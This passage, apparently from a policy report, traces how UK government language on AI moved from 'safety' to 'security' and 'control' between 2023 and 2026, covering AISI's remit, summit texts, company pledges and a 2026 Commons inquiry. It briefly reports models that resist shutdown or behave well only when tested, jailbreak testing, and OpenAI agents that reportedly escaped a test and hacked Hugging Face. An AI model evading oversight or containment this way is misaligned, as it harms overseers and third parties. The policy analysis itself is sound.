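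The summit's agenda was far narrower than the definition of "safety", which could cover almost any harm from AI. The agenda covered only misuse, such as biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control. Officials left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to other international processes and to national governments.

In *What does the future of AI look like?*, Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, called misuse and loss of control the areas of "biggest potential risk for the global community". According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the participants also discussed wider effects on society but found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing".

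*UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by the American think tank CSIS, records that this emphasis was controversial at the time, although CSIS thought the summit a substantive contribution. Noel Sharkey's and Jack Stilgoe's complaints about "frontier AI" were really about this agenda. Critics also objected that people already being harmed by AI were not at the summit. Officials limited it to about 100 participants and wanted those "who have already done thinking in this area". That criterion would probably exclude people who know about harm from AI through experience, such as someone whom a computer has wrongly turned down for a job.

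The organisers did not deny that present harms matter, but said other bodies were already working on them, including the OECD, the Council of Europe and, in Britain, the regulators applying the white paper. They said the meeting had to be small to keep the discussion focused. Before the summit, they held workshops with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the Royal Society and techUK, and took questions from the public online. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit summary of pre-summit engagement* says they welcomed discussion of "the broadest possible impacts of AI".

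Dividing the work this way is sensible if the other bodies can do their share. A summit on weapons and loss of control did not need to repeat what the OECD was doing. But in Britain, people responding to the white paper had already described harms that no regulator clearly covered, and the organisers were sending the critics back to that process. The organisers' answer about attendance is weaker, because none of the four workshop partners spoke for patients, workers or benefit claimants. Three were research bodies, and the fourth, techUK, represents the technology industry. Officials also invited these wider views after they had published the summit's objectives.

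### What the AI Safety Institute would do

The institute that ministers launched at the summit had a wider remit than the summit itself. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gives it three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on making them safer, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The UK government repeated the scope note's definition of safety with two additions, "understanding" harms as well as preventing them, and "social" harms. It kept AI security as a separate term and put both safety and security within the institute's scope. The taskforce's work on public services and British AI capability stayed with civil servants in the department rather than moving to the institute.

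The institute's mission "to minimise surprise" meant warning people. It was not a regulator, had no say over whether a company released a model, and would never declare a system "safe". Refusing to declare systems safe is odd for a safety institute but technically sound, because a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a test that finds nothing may have been a poor one.

The UK government named four areas for early evaluations. The first was "dual-use capabilities", meaning abilities as useful to criminals as to everyone else, for instance in chemistry or programming. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* describes one way to test them, the "human uplift" study, which compares what people can do with AI to what they can do with existing tools such as internet search.

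In an invented example, testers ask two groups of 100 people to plan a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles a dangerous one. In the group with only a search engine, 30 succeed. In the group that also has an AI model, 45 succeed, so the uplift from the model is 15 percentage points. Reporting only the 45 would make the model look three times as dangerous as it is, because 30 in every 100 people succeed without it.

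Evaluations of societal impacts cover psychological harm, privacy, manipulation, bias and effects on democracy. Testers might ask a chatbot for advice on salary negotiations, changing only whether the user is a man or a woman, and compare the sums it suggests. Some of these harms appear only when large numbers of people use a system, so officials expected to do part of this work after release, using incident reports and data on how people use models. Ministers had asked the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to work on largely the same concerns in 2018, and the institute was to build on the centre's work.

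"System safety and security" concerns whether a model's protections hold. If a company has trained its chatbot to refuse questions about nerve agents, testers try to get an answer by rephrasing the question or splitting it into innocent-looking parts. They also consider whether thieves could steal the model's weights, the numbers it has learned in training, because whoever has the weights can train the refusals away. "Safety" has a much narrower meaning in this heading than in the institute's name, close to what David Leslie called robustness in 2019.

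Evaluations for loss of control test whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself to other computers or adapt when people try to stop it. Many of these tests involve AI agents, which make longer plans and use tools such as web browsers with little supervision. A tester might give an agent a task on a sealed network, begin to shut it down halfway through, and watch what it does. Officials wanted to measure both "abilities and tendencies", which call for different tests because a model may be good at deception but rarely attempt it, or attempt it often and be easily caught.

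The institute's remit therefore gave the summit's critics part of what they wanted. When the UK government announced the institute, it promised to explore risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. In February 2024 the institute's chair announced that Chris Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford, would lead its research on societal impacts, and that testing of models before release had begun (Hogarth, 2024). On its first anniversary, AISI explained its purpose using the examples of cyber attacks, models that resist human control, and the manipulation of whole populations. These are all risks to society, but they don't include the ordinary unfairness that Sharkey had complained about.

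### Safety, innovation and inclusivity in Seoul

Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024 and called it simply the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* promised talks on making AI more inclusive and encouraging innovation, as well as on safety. Leaders of ten countries and the EU then declared that safety, innovation and inclusivity are "interrelated goals". The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer statement with a chapter on each. Both texts are in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

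In the safety chapter, ministers wrote that it was imperative to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks", but most of the detail is about severe ones. They described models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by deception or copying themselves. The innovation chapter covers energy use and help for start-ups. The inclusivity chapter is about sharing AI's benefits fairly between and within countries, through education, training and support for more languages.

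The governments named both "bias" and "fairness" at Bletchley, but neither word appears in the leaders' or the ministers' texts from Seoul. Inclusivity did not replace them, because it concerns people who might miss the benefits of AI, not people whom a biased system has rejected.

The Bletchley Declaration uses "security" only in "food security" and "cybersecurity", while the Seoul ministerial statement uses the phrase "safety and security" four times. Nine months after the Seoul statement, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

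The Independent reported that China took part in the Seoul talks but did not sign the ministerial statement. The organisers had invited it only to the ministers' meeting, as they had at Bletchley, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. The Seoul statement placed more demands on governments than the Bletchley text did. Governments were to work with companies to identify the point at which a model's risks become severe, and they hoped to have proposals ready for the following summit in France. This fits the idea that the vagueness of the Bletchley text had helped China agree to it, though China may have had other reasons.

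### What the companies promised

Sixteen organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu, made voluntary promises at Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, shows that each promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit of February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be "intolerable", and explain how the company would keep its models below them and what it would do if it could not. In the extreme, companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

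Suppose the company that built the model in the uplift example has set its threshold at 10 percentage points. The model's uplift is 15 points, so the company trains it to refuse more requests and repeats the study. The company may release the model if the uplift falls to 4, but should withhold it if nothing brings the uplift below 10.

The company chooses the threshold and runs the study, and takes advice from its government "as appropriate". The text also allows companies to change their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons. Paragraph IV contains the promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model, so a company could arguably withdraw even that promise and still comply with the wording of the commitments.

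Many companies published frameworks. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists six signatories that had not, including Mistral and Zhipu. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve developers and found many of the commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. The median score was about 18 per cent, and a company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would have scored 54 per cent.

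In July 2026 reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near dangerous thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says that several companies had published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, but that these still "have weak teeth".

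### A network of institutes

The leaders at Seoul also stated a "shared ambition to develop an international network" of bodies like AISI. They wanted the institutes to share information about models, exchange tests and data, and make their methods compatible, so that institutes in different countries could interpret each other's results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission. Kenya had joined, although its leaders had not signed in Seoul.

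The network kept "safety" in its name for about a year. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*, 2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announced that Britain would coordinate its work. Joint testing had been part of the plan since Seoul, so the new name describes work that the members already intended to do. Since the renaming, they have met again in Seoul and published guidance on evaluation (UK AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*).

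### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support a report on the state of the science, and the British government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead it. AISI provided the secretariat, but the scientists had full control over the content and made no policy recommendations. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), an interim version produced with 75 experts, was ready in time for the Seoul summit. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025, and the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), in February 2026.

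All three versions sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from widespread use of AI across society. The interim version and the first full edition cover nearly the same risks, but the 2026 edition has separate sections for fewer of them.

| Kind of risk | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content, manipulation, cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons | The same four |
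| Malfunctions | Unreliability, bias, loss of control | Unreliability, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Jobs, unequal research capacity between countries, market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright | Jobs, human autonomy |

Bengio and colleagues wrote that they had narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI's abilities. They justified this with the Bletchley Declaration's sentence about "particular safety risks", while acknowledging that the governments had also recognised fairness and privacy, which the declaration covers in the preceding paragraph.

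This brought the report closer to Britain's agenda for the 2023 summit, though the two differ. The 2026 edition still covers jobs, which the British organisers had left to other forums. It also adds the risks that people who rely on AI will think less critically and that users of "AI companion" apps will become lonelier. The experts chose the risks that are least understood scientifically, so the omission of bias does not mean they had stopped regarding it as harmful. Even so, the change is a clear case of "AI safety" narrowing in an official series, at a time when Fearnley and Habli saw the term widening elsewhere.

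The evidence for the remaining risks became firmer. In 2024 Bengio wrote that AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks "could emerge" and that researchers disagreed about how likely they were. By the 2026 edition, criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyber attacks. Several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues also reported that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested. This undermines evaluations like AISI's, because a dangerous model may pass by behaving well only during the test. The field was changing so quickly that the experts began issuing updates between editions, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

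The United States had a representative on the advisory panel for the first two versions but is not among the countries named for the third. A separate United Nations panel has taken up bias, privacy and the environment. Its first report, in July 2026, covers human rights, democracy, child safety and environmental effects, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio is one of the panel's two chairs.

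British ministers wrote forewords for each edition. In January 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, and the French minister Clara Chappaz wrote that "safety brings trust!" A year later Kanishka Narayan looked forward to AI that delivers "security, opportunity and growth", and used the word "safety" only when giving the report's title.

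## From "safety" to "security" in 2025

In the 2024 election campaign, Labour promised to regulate by law what the Conservatives had left to voluntary agreements. Its manifesto said it would "ensure the safe development and use of AI models" by introducing "binding regulation" for the few companies that build the most powerful ones, and by banning the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. "Safe" had two meanings here, one concerning frontier AI and the other online abuse. Computer Weekly quoted the promise, a single sentence, from the UK-wide manifesto, and it also appears in *Kickstart economic growth*, the economic chapter of the Welsh edition.

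Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had been more specific. According to Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, he had said that Labour would put the AI Safety Institute (AISI) on "a statutory footing" and make frontier AI companies release their safety data. Either change would have strengthened AISI considerably, because ministers had set it up without legislation and could close it the same way, and it tested models only because companies chose to give it access.

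The promise was weaker by 17 July, when the King read out the government's programme to Parliament. In the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), ministers promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. The published text names a bill in square brackets after most of the promised laws, including those on bus services and football, but not after this one. Euronews (2024) reported that many people had expected an AI bill. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), a London research body that studies how AI affects society, welcomed the commitment and asked for a bill "as soon as is practicable".

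### The January document without "safety"

Six months later ministers published a plan for growth, the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). Kyle had commissioned it from Matt Clifford, one of Rishi Sunak's two representatives for the Bletchley summit. Clifford made 50 recommendations, mostly about computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services.

TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* repeated a report by TechCrunch, another technology site, that a government document of January 2025 did not mention "harm", "safety" or "threat". TechRadar called this document the "Plan for Change", which is the Labour government's general list of targets. But the contents TechRadar described, such as "Growth Zones" for data centres and the use of public data to train models, come from Clifford's proposals.

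This claim is mostly wrong about the Action Plan, which omits only one of the three words, "harm". "Safety" appears more than a dozen times, counting mentions of the AI Safety Institute, and one section is about "safe and trusted AI development and adoption". "Threat" appears in a line about police software that detects threats.

The reporters were probably thinking of the UK government's press release, *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025). TechRadar quoted a phrase about AI being "mainlined into the veins" of public services, and almost the same phrase appears in the press release but not in the Action Plan. The press release contains neither "harm" nor "threat". It uses "safety" only once, in a comment from the head of Salesforce's business in Britain and Ireland, and that single use is all that makes the reporters' claim false. In their own part of the release,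 ministers did not discuss any danger from AI. They did promise to unlock public data "safely and securely", which is close to how "safe" was used in 2017.

A press release is written to sell a policy, so the missing words are good evidence of how Keir Starmer's government wanted to present AI that week. They do little to show that the government had given up on safety, since a Command Paper it published the same day recommended spending more on safety.

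Clifford treated safety largely as a way to speed up the use of AI. He wrote that good regulation and assurance can "fuel fast, wide and safe development and adoption". To him, the risks of investing too little seemed "much greater than the risks from the opposite". If regulators proved too cautious, the government might consider creating a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" to license trials of AI products that override a sector's rules. A company might then try out software for reading X-rays without meeting all the medicines regulator's requirements, and the new body would be liable for the risks. Clifford suggested testing this idea on a small scale first.

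On frontier AI, Clifford recommended that AISI "maintain and expand" three kinds of research: model evaluations, "foundational safety" (how to make models safe) and "societal resilience" (how well society can withstand AI's effects). He also recommended that ministers quickly say how they would regulate frontier models, and that any regulation preserve the trust AISI had built up, presumably with the companies that let it test their models.

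Ministers replied the same day in a second Command Paper, the government response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). They agreed to the research recommendation, promised to consult on a law about the "critical risks" of the next generation of the most powerful models, and said they intended to make AISI a statutory body. They set a timetable of spring 2025 for all this. Even here, they listed "regulatory certainty to help kickstart growth" first among the law's purposes and the protection of citizens second.

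### Declining to sign in Paris

The next summit in the series that began at Bletchley, which France called the AI Action Summit, took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed its closing statement, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Britain and the United States did not sign.

The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* gives the UK's reasons for not signing. A government spokesperson said that ministers "agreed with much" of the text but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street added that the text did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*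 (2025). In July, Twycross (2025), a minister in the culture department, gave a member of the Lords the same explanation in nearly identical words.

Both complaints are accurate. The Paris statement covers the gap between rich and poor countries, jobs, energy use and the concentration of AI in a few companies. It does not mention weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control or national security. "Safe" appears in a long list of adjectives, between "ethical" and "secure". On governance, the participants recommitted to a dialogue and a scientific panel at the United Nations and agreed to avoid duplicating each other's efforts, but did not decide who would do what.

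However, governments often sign statements that leave out things they care about. Britain had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which was also vague about governance. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with". Ministers had objected only to what the statement left out. At the summit, they also signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity, so they were not boycotting it.

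Commentators disagreed about what the refusal meant for AI safety. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact thought it risked Britain's credibility as a leader in "safe, ethical and trustworthy AI innovation". *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the defence and security think tank RUSI, suggested that the refusal could show a willingness "to defend the Bletchley legacy". The Law Gazette said Britain and the United States had "apparently contrary reasons" for not signing, with Britain finding the text too vague and the Americans disliking regulation.

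RUSI's reading fits the Paris text, which would not have committed its signatories to do anything about severe risks. It fits less well with what British government spokespeople said. They spoke about security and did not mention safety or Bletchley, even though the statement they were rejecting praised the Bletchley summit by name. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) treats the refusal as part of a turn towards American priorities, which Downing Street denied.

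### What Kyle told the press and Parliament

On 14 February, three days after the Paris summit ended, Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute. The UK government issued a press release titled *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. On 24 February Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons committee on science and technology, and made a written statement to Parliament titled *AI Security Institute*.

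| | Press release, 14 February | Letter, 24 February | Written statement, 24 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | The same | The same |
| Bias and freedom of speech | AISI "will not focus" on them | AISI "will not focus" on them; the department works on bias elsewhere | AISI's work "doesn't centre on" them; the department works on bias elsewhere |
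| Risks from the models themselves | Not mentioned | Included | Included |
| How much is changing | The work "won't change", but this is a "reset" | The new name "better reflects" AISI's focus | AISI has "always focussed on" these priorities |

Kyle already used "security" to mean more than national security. He included fraud and images of child abuse, which are crimes against individuals. A new criminal misuse team was to study such crimes with the Home Office, and one of its tasks was to find ways to stop abusers from using AI to make these images.

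The accounts differ in how new they make the policy sound. In the press release, national security and protection from crime "will become founding principles" of Britain's approach to AI, starting "from today". In the written statement, they "will continue to be a driving principle". "Will not focus" on bias suggests a decision about the future, while "doesn't centre on" bias suggests that AISI had never done much work on it. The most likely reason for these differences is the audience, since a press office needs something new to announce and a minister can expect fewer questions from Parliament if little seems to have changed.

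The greatest difference concerns loss of control. All the dangers in the press release involve people who misuse AI, such as what Kyle called "those who would look to use AI against our institutions". Meyer (2025) concluded in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, published in Fortune as the news broke, that AISI "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok". That was a fair reading of the press release, but Kyle's two texts of 24 February contradict it. Both cite the *International AI Safety Report* and warn that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. Kyle wrote that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, but "we cannot afford to ignore them".

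Kyle may have added this passage to answer such criticism, or because a letter gave him more room than a press release. Either way, anyone who relied on the press release would have misunderstood AISI's remit.

All of these texts still used "safe", but now mostly to describe people. AISI's evidence would help "keep the country safe", and a government's main job was to ensure that its citizens were "safe and protected". Kyle applied the word to AI only when describing the department's work on assurance, which would help organisations adopt the technology "safely and responsibly".

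### Did the institute's work change?

Readers can check Kyle's claim that the work "won't change" against AISI's earlier work. In 2023 ministers gave AISI four areas for early evaluations: abilities that criminals could use, societal impacts, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of control. In January 2025 they agreed that it should expand its research on societal resilience.

| Area of work | Before the renaming | What ministers wrote in February 2025 |
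|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Early evaluations | Continues, with help from the defence ministry's scientists |
| Cyber attacks | Early evaluations | Continues, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre |
| Fraud and child abuse images | Part of a general concern with criminal use | A new team, working with the Home Office |
| Loss of control | Early evaluations | Missing from the press release, included ten days later |
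| Making models safe in the first place | "Foundational safety" research | Not mentioned |
| Manipulation and other effects on society | Evaluations and research grants | Not mentioned |
| Bias | Evaluations and research grants | No longer a focus |

The claim holds for weapons and cyber attacks. AISI was still testing models on simulated cyber attacks in spring 2026. The claim also holds for loss of control, since the government told the Lords in December 2025 that AISI was gathering evidence on superintelligent AI.

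It also holds for some work that ministers had stopped mentioning. AISI has since funded research on alignment (keeping AI systems to their designers' goals), and its researchers have continued to study how chatbots change people's political opinions. AISI seems to have kept the part of its societal risk work that concerns manipulation, although Meyer wrote that it was "no longer keeping an eye on societal risks".

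The claim is wrong about bias. Meyer points out that AISI had explicitly addressed the danger that AI would reinforce society's biases when used in transport or the emergency services, and had invited grant applications on such topics. eWeek called the renaming "a significant departure from its original mandate", quoting the government's 2023 promise to look at bias and misinformation. But freedom of speech was not among the four areas of evaluation, so dropping it probably changed little for AISI.

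Ian Hogarth, who still chaired AISI, said in the press release that its focus "from the start has been on security". This is largely true of its priorities, judging by his 2023 case for the taskforce that became AISI. But an institute's remit can narrow while its focus stays the same. If an institute had 100 researchers and ministers moved the only five who studied bias to work on fraud, they could truthfully say that 95 per cent of the work was unchanged, even though all the work on bias had stopped.

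### Who would look for bias now?

Meyer asked the government who would monitor bias in AI if AISI did not, and had no reply by publication. Kyle answered on 24 February that the department was supporting new ways to reduce bias and discrimination through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, and was working on AI assurance.

Both are useful, but neither obviously replaces what AISI could have done. Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot that advises women to ask for lower salaries than men with the same qualifications. AISI's planned evaluations could have found this before release. The Fairness Innovation Challenge might help someone develop a remedy, and an assurance firm might find the problem if a customer paid it to look. Kyle did not name anyone whose job was to test the most advanced models for bias before the public used them.

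Birtwistle made a similar criticism, telling Fortune that the government appeared to be "signaling it no longer sees bias and discrimination as a priority concern" and that it was unclear whether anyone still planned to deal with the harms AISI was dropping. The first point is slightly overstated, given the schemes Kyle later listed. The second is stronger, because ministers had promised in 2023 to deal with these harms through AISI.

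There is a reasonable case for the government's choice. Many organisations can study bias with ordinary access to a chatbot, but very few can test whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent, because that testing requires secret information and specialists whom the state already employs. If AISI could do only one of these jobs well, it should do the testing that few others can do. Kyle came close to this argument when he wrote to Onwurah that there had been a "clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months in the AI abilities most relevant to national security. But he gave a different reason in the letter for leaving out bias, that the new name matches "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute", and he offered no evidence of what the public expected.

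### AI Now's objection

AI Now, an American research institute that studies the social effects of AI, objected instead to AISI's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research organisation. In a statement on the renaming, AI Now's chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning its attention to the use of frontier AI within defence and national security.

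Khlaaf worried that these systems could themselves make a country less secure. Frontier models have weaknesses that attackers can exploit. If the armed forces train a model on sensitive information, an enemy may be able to extract that information. Khlaaf welcomed the possibility that AISI would investigate such dangers, but warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that approved systems "under the banner of security" before they were ready. The statement calls for "independent safety critical evaluation", insulated from partnerships with industry.

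A safety engineer's objection to the word "security" is that a body that thinks mainly about enemies may focus on what they could do with AI and pay less attention to whether its own side's AI works. Within the Ministry of Defence, the Defence Safety Authority was responsible for that second problem.

AISI was less likely to approve a system too early than Khlaaf's warning suggests, because under its founding paper it would never declare a system safe. The point about independence is harder to answer. In the same press release, the UK government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services and help the economy. Sovereign AI, the unit that negotiated the agreement, was separate from AISI but belonged to the same department. That department now wanted Anthropic's help with economic growth and was also responsible for testing its models. AISI's tests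 could still be honest, but its critics had a good reason to ask for more independence.

### Was "security" the more exact word?

Kyle and Hogarth both defended the new name as a better description of AISI's work. They were right about the work on deliberate misuse, and "safety" had led some people to think AISI would deal with everything from biased hiring tools to unreliable chatbots.

Some of the press read the new name too narrowly, as referring to cybersecurity. TechRadar described a shift "towards cybersecurity". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* reported that AISI would now be "dedicated to developing strategies to counter AI cyber threats". The press release lists cyber attacks alongside weapons, fraud and child abuse. Readers of the technology press are used to "security" meaning computer security, so the word was less precise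 than its defenders hoped.

Loss of control fits the new name less well, since there may be no attacker. One can still defend "security" by comparing an AI system that evades control to a disloyal employee, since security staff guard against insiders as well as intruders. They can also restrict what an AI agent can reach without first deciding whether it has intentions. Kyle did not make this argument. The written statement moves from the "security risks of today" to the "risks of tomorrow", in which it includes the models themselves.

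Fearnley and Habli argue that the meaning of "safety" had gradually widened to cover new kinds of harm. In 2025 the meaning of "security" widened too. In Kyle's texts it covered national security, crime and machines that escape human control.

None of the three texts of February 2025 mentions ordinary accidents, such as a chatbot telling a patient to take ten times the correct dose of a medicine. The government's 2023 definition of safety covered this kind of harm, even though it involves no attack and no loss of control over the chatbot. The new name was clearer about criminals and enemies, but it left out accidents, the kind of harm that "safety" describes best. Existing regulators might deal with some of these cases.

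The government soon used the new vocabulary for the law that Labour had promised. In July 2025, a year after the King's Speech, it had still not introduced a bill. Twycross wrote that ministers remained "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation" and were refining their proposals. The manifesto had promised the law to ensure "safe development and use", but Twycross wrote that it must fit "a broader global approach to AI security" and would help make Britain a world leader in "AI security".

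## "Human control" in the documents of 2026

India hosted the next summit in the series in February 2026. That spring the British government still described its policy much as it had in 2023. In a written answer of 28 April (reproduced by Parallel Parliament), Kanishka Narayan wrote that regulators should deal with "the vast majority of AI systems" at the point of use, while AISI gathered evidence about the risks.

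Seven months later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wanted an international agreement on "AI safety", although the government had taken "safety" out of the name of its institute in 2025.

### The escaped agents

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September about an incident involving OpenAI agents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). By her account, several agents got past the limits of a test in July by communicating through an unauthorised message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. She asked what the incident meant for "the UK's AI safety framework", whether companies had to report such events, and whether ministers still thought voluntary commitments were enough.

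The incident fell partly under "security" and partly under "safety". For Hugging Face it was a break-in by an outsider, which is a matter of security, while for OpenAI it was a failure of its own software during a test, which an engineer would call a matter of safety. The term "loss of control" applies to both views of the incident.

At first ministers responded mostly by talking about security. When researchers, including one from Anthropic, warned of catastrophe in September, a Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that Britain was "a world leader in AI security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that the government's overriding priority was "the safety and security of the British people". Here, as in Peter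 Kyle's letter of 2025, "safety" referred to people rather than to AI. Narayan added that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", a statement that did not commit them to any.

Other governments had begun to use "control" by then. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint statement by heads of state published on 21 September, warned of "serious risks to safety and security" and described AI systems that had got around the safeguards in tests. The next day, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham planned to broker a global agreement when Britain chaired the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Governments abroad also continued to use "safety and security", for instance in the title of the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety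 and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), issued on 9 November.

### Loss of control and the cyber bill

On 12 October ministers announced measures on AI risks, most of them about cyber attacks. Narayan wanted Britain to be "one of the hardest countries in the world to attack using artificial intelligence". Two pilots had already used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems, and ministers would extend the programme.

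The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, toughens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and managed IT providers, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The Cabinet Office announced that the government would "explore strengthening" parts of the bill and the wider regime to protect these services from AI risks, including loss of control, "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". Ministers had not yet drafted a change to the law.

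The definition is narrower than the one in the government's discussion paper of October 2023, which also counted people gradually handing decisions to systems with the wrong goals. The new definition excludes that case because such systems do not evade anyone. But it is also quite broad, because it covers an agent that evades its supervisors for ten minutes before they shut it down.

Cyber-resilience law is an awkward fit for this risk because it puts duties mainly on the organisations that might be attacked. Suppose an overseas company is testing an agent, which escapes and disrupts a hospital's booking system. The hospital would have to report the attack if it was serious. Ministers still had to work out details such as whether the company would have to report the escape, partly with "the operators who would need to deliver them". If the company stopped the agent before it escaped, the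 hospital would never know. Only the company, which would have the most reason to keep quiet, could report the event.

Ministers had noticed this problem and promised to look at how people could identify and report near misses. They also asked AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre to work out how to respond to incidents involving agents. Such incidents might spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Ministers also promised support for AI verification, meaning ways to check what companies claim about how they built and tested a system. Narayan told companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but no law required them to comply.

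### The committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee announced a long-term inquiry in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The headline used the phrase "security risks", but the inquiry is called "AI adoption, safety and governance". In the announcement, Byrne said that companies must not have "freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control". The next day, Byrne's committee questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of those two companies, Meta and Google DeepMind, before hearing from AISI and government officials.

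The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the inquiry's first report, *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security*, on 18 November 2026. The committee found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI, and listed ten gaps.

| What the committee found missing | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Nobody has officially decided how much risk is too much |
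| Statutory powers of access to models | AISI can test a model before release only if the company agrees |
| Independent verification of safety claims | The public has to rely on what companies report about their own tests |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | A company can use a dangerous model on its own premises without meeting any special rules |
| Safety evidence before release | A company need not first show that its model is safe enough |
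| Mandatory incident reporting | A company can keep an agent's escape to itself |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Ministers cannot stop a release they consider dangerous |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | A developer can publish a model's weights, which nobody can then recall |
| Liability and redress | People harmed by AI may have no adequate way to get compensation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees who report dangers take a personal risk |

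The table's first entry is similar to the definition of "safe" in safety engineering, which also requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. The committee thought this decision "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". At present, companies largely make it themselves when they choose the thresholds in their safety frameworks.

The Hugging Face incident shows why the committee did not concentrate only on releases. The agents escaped during a test, so a requirement for safety evidence before release might have applied too late. Containment rules would have applied during the test, and with a duty to report incidents, the government would have learned of the escape promptly. A regulator who waits for a product would also miss companies' use of unreleased models to help build the next ones, because that work happens inside the company.

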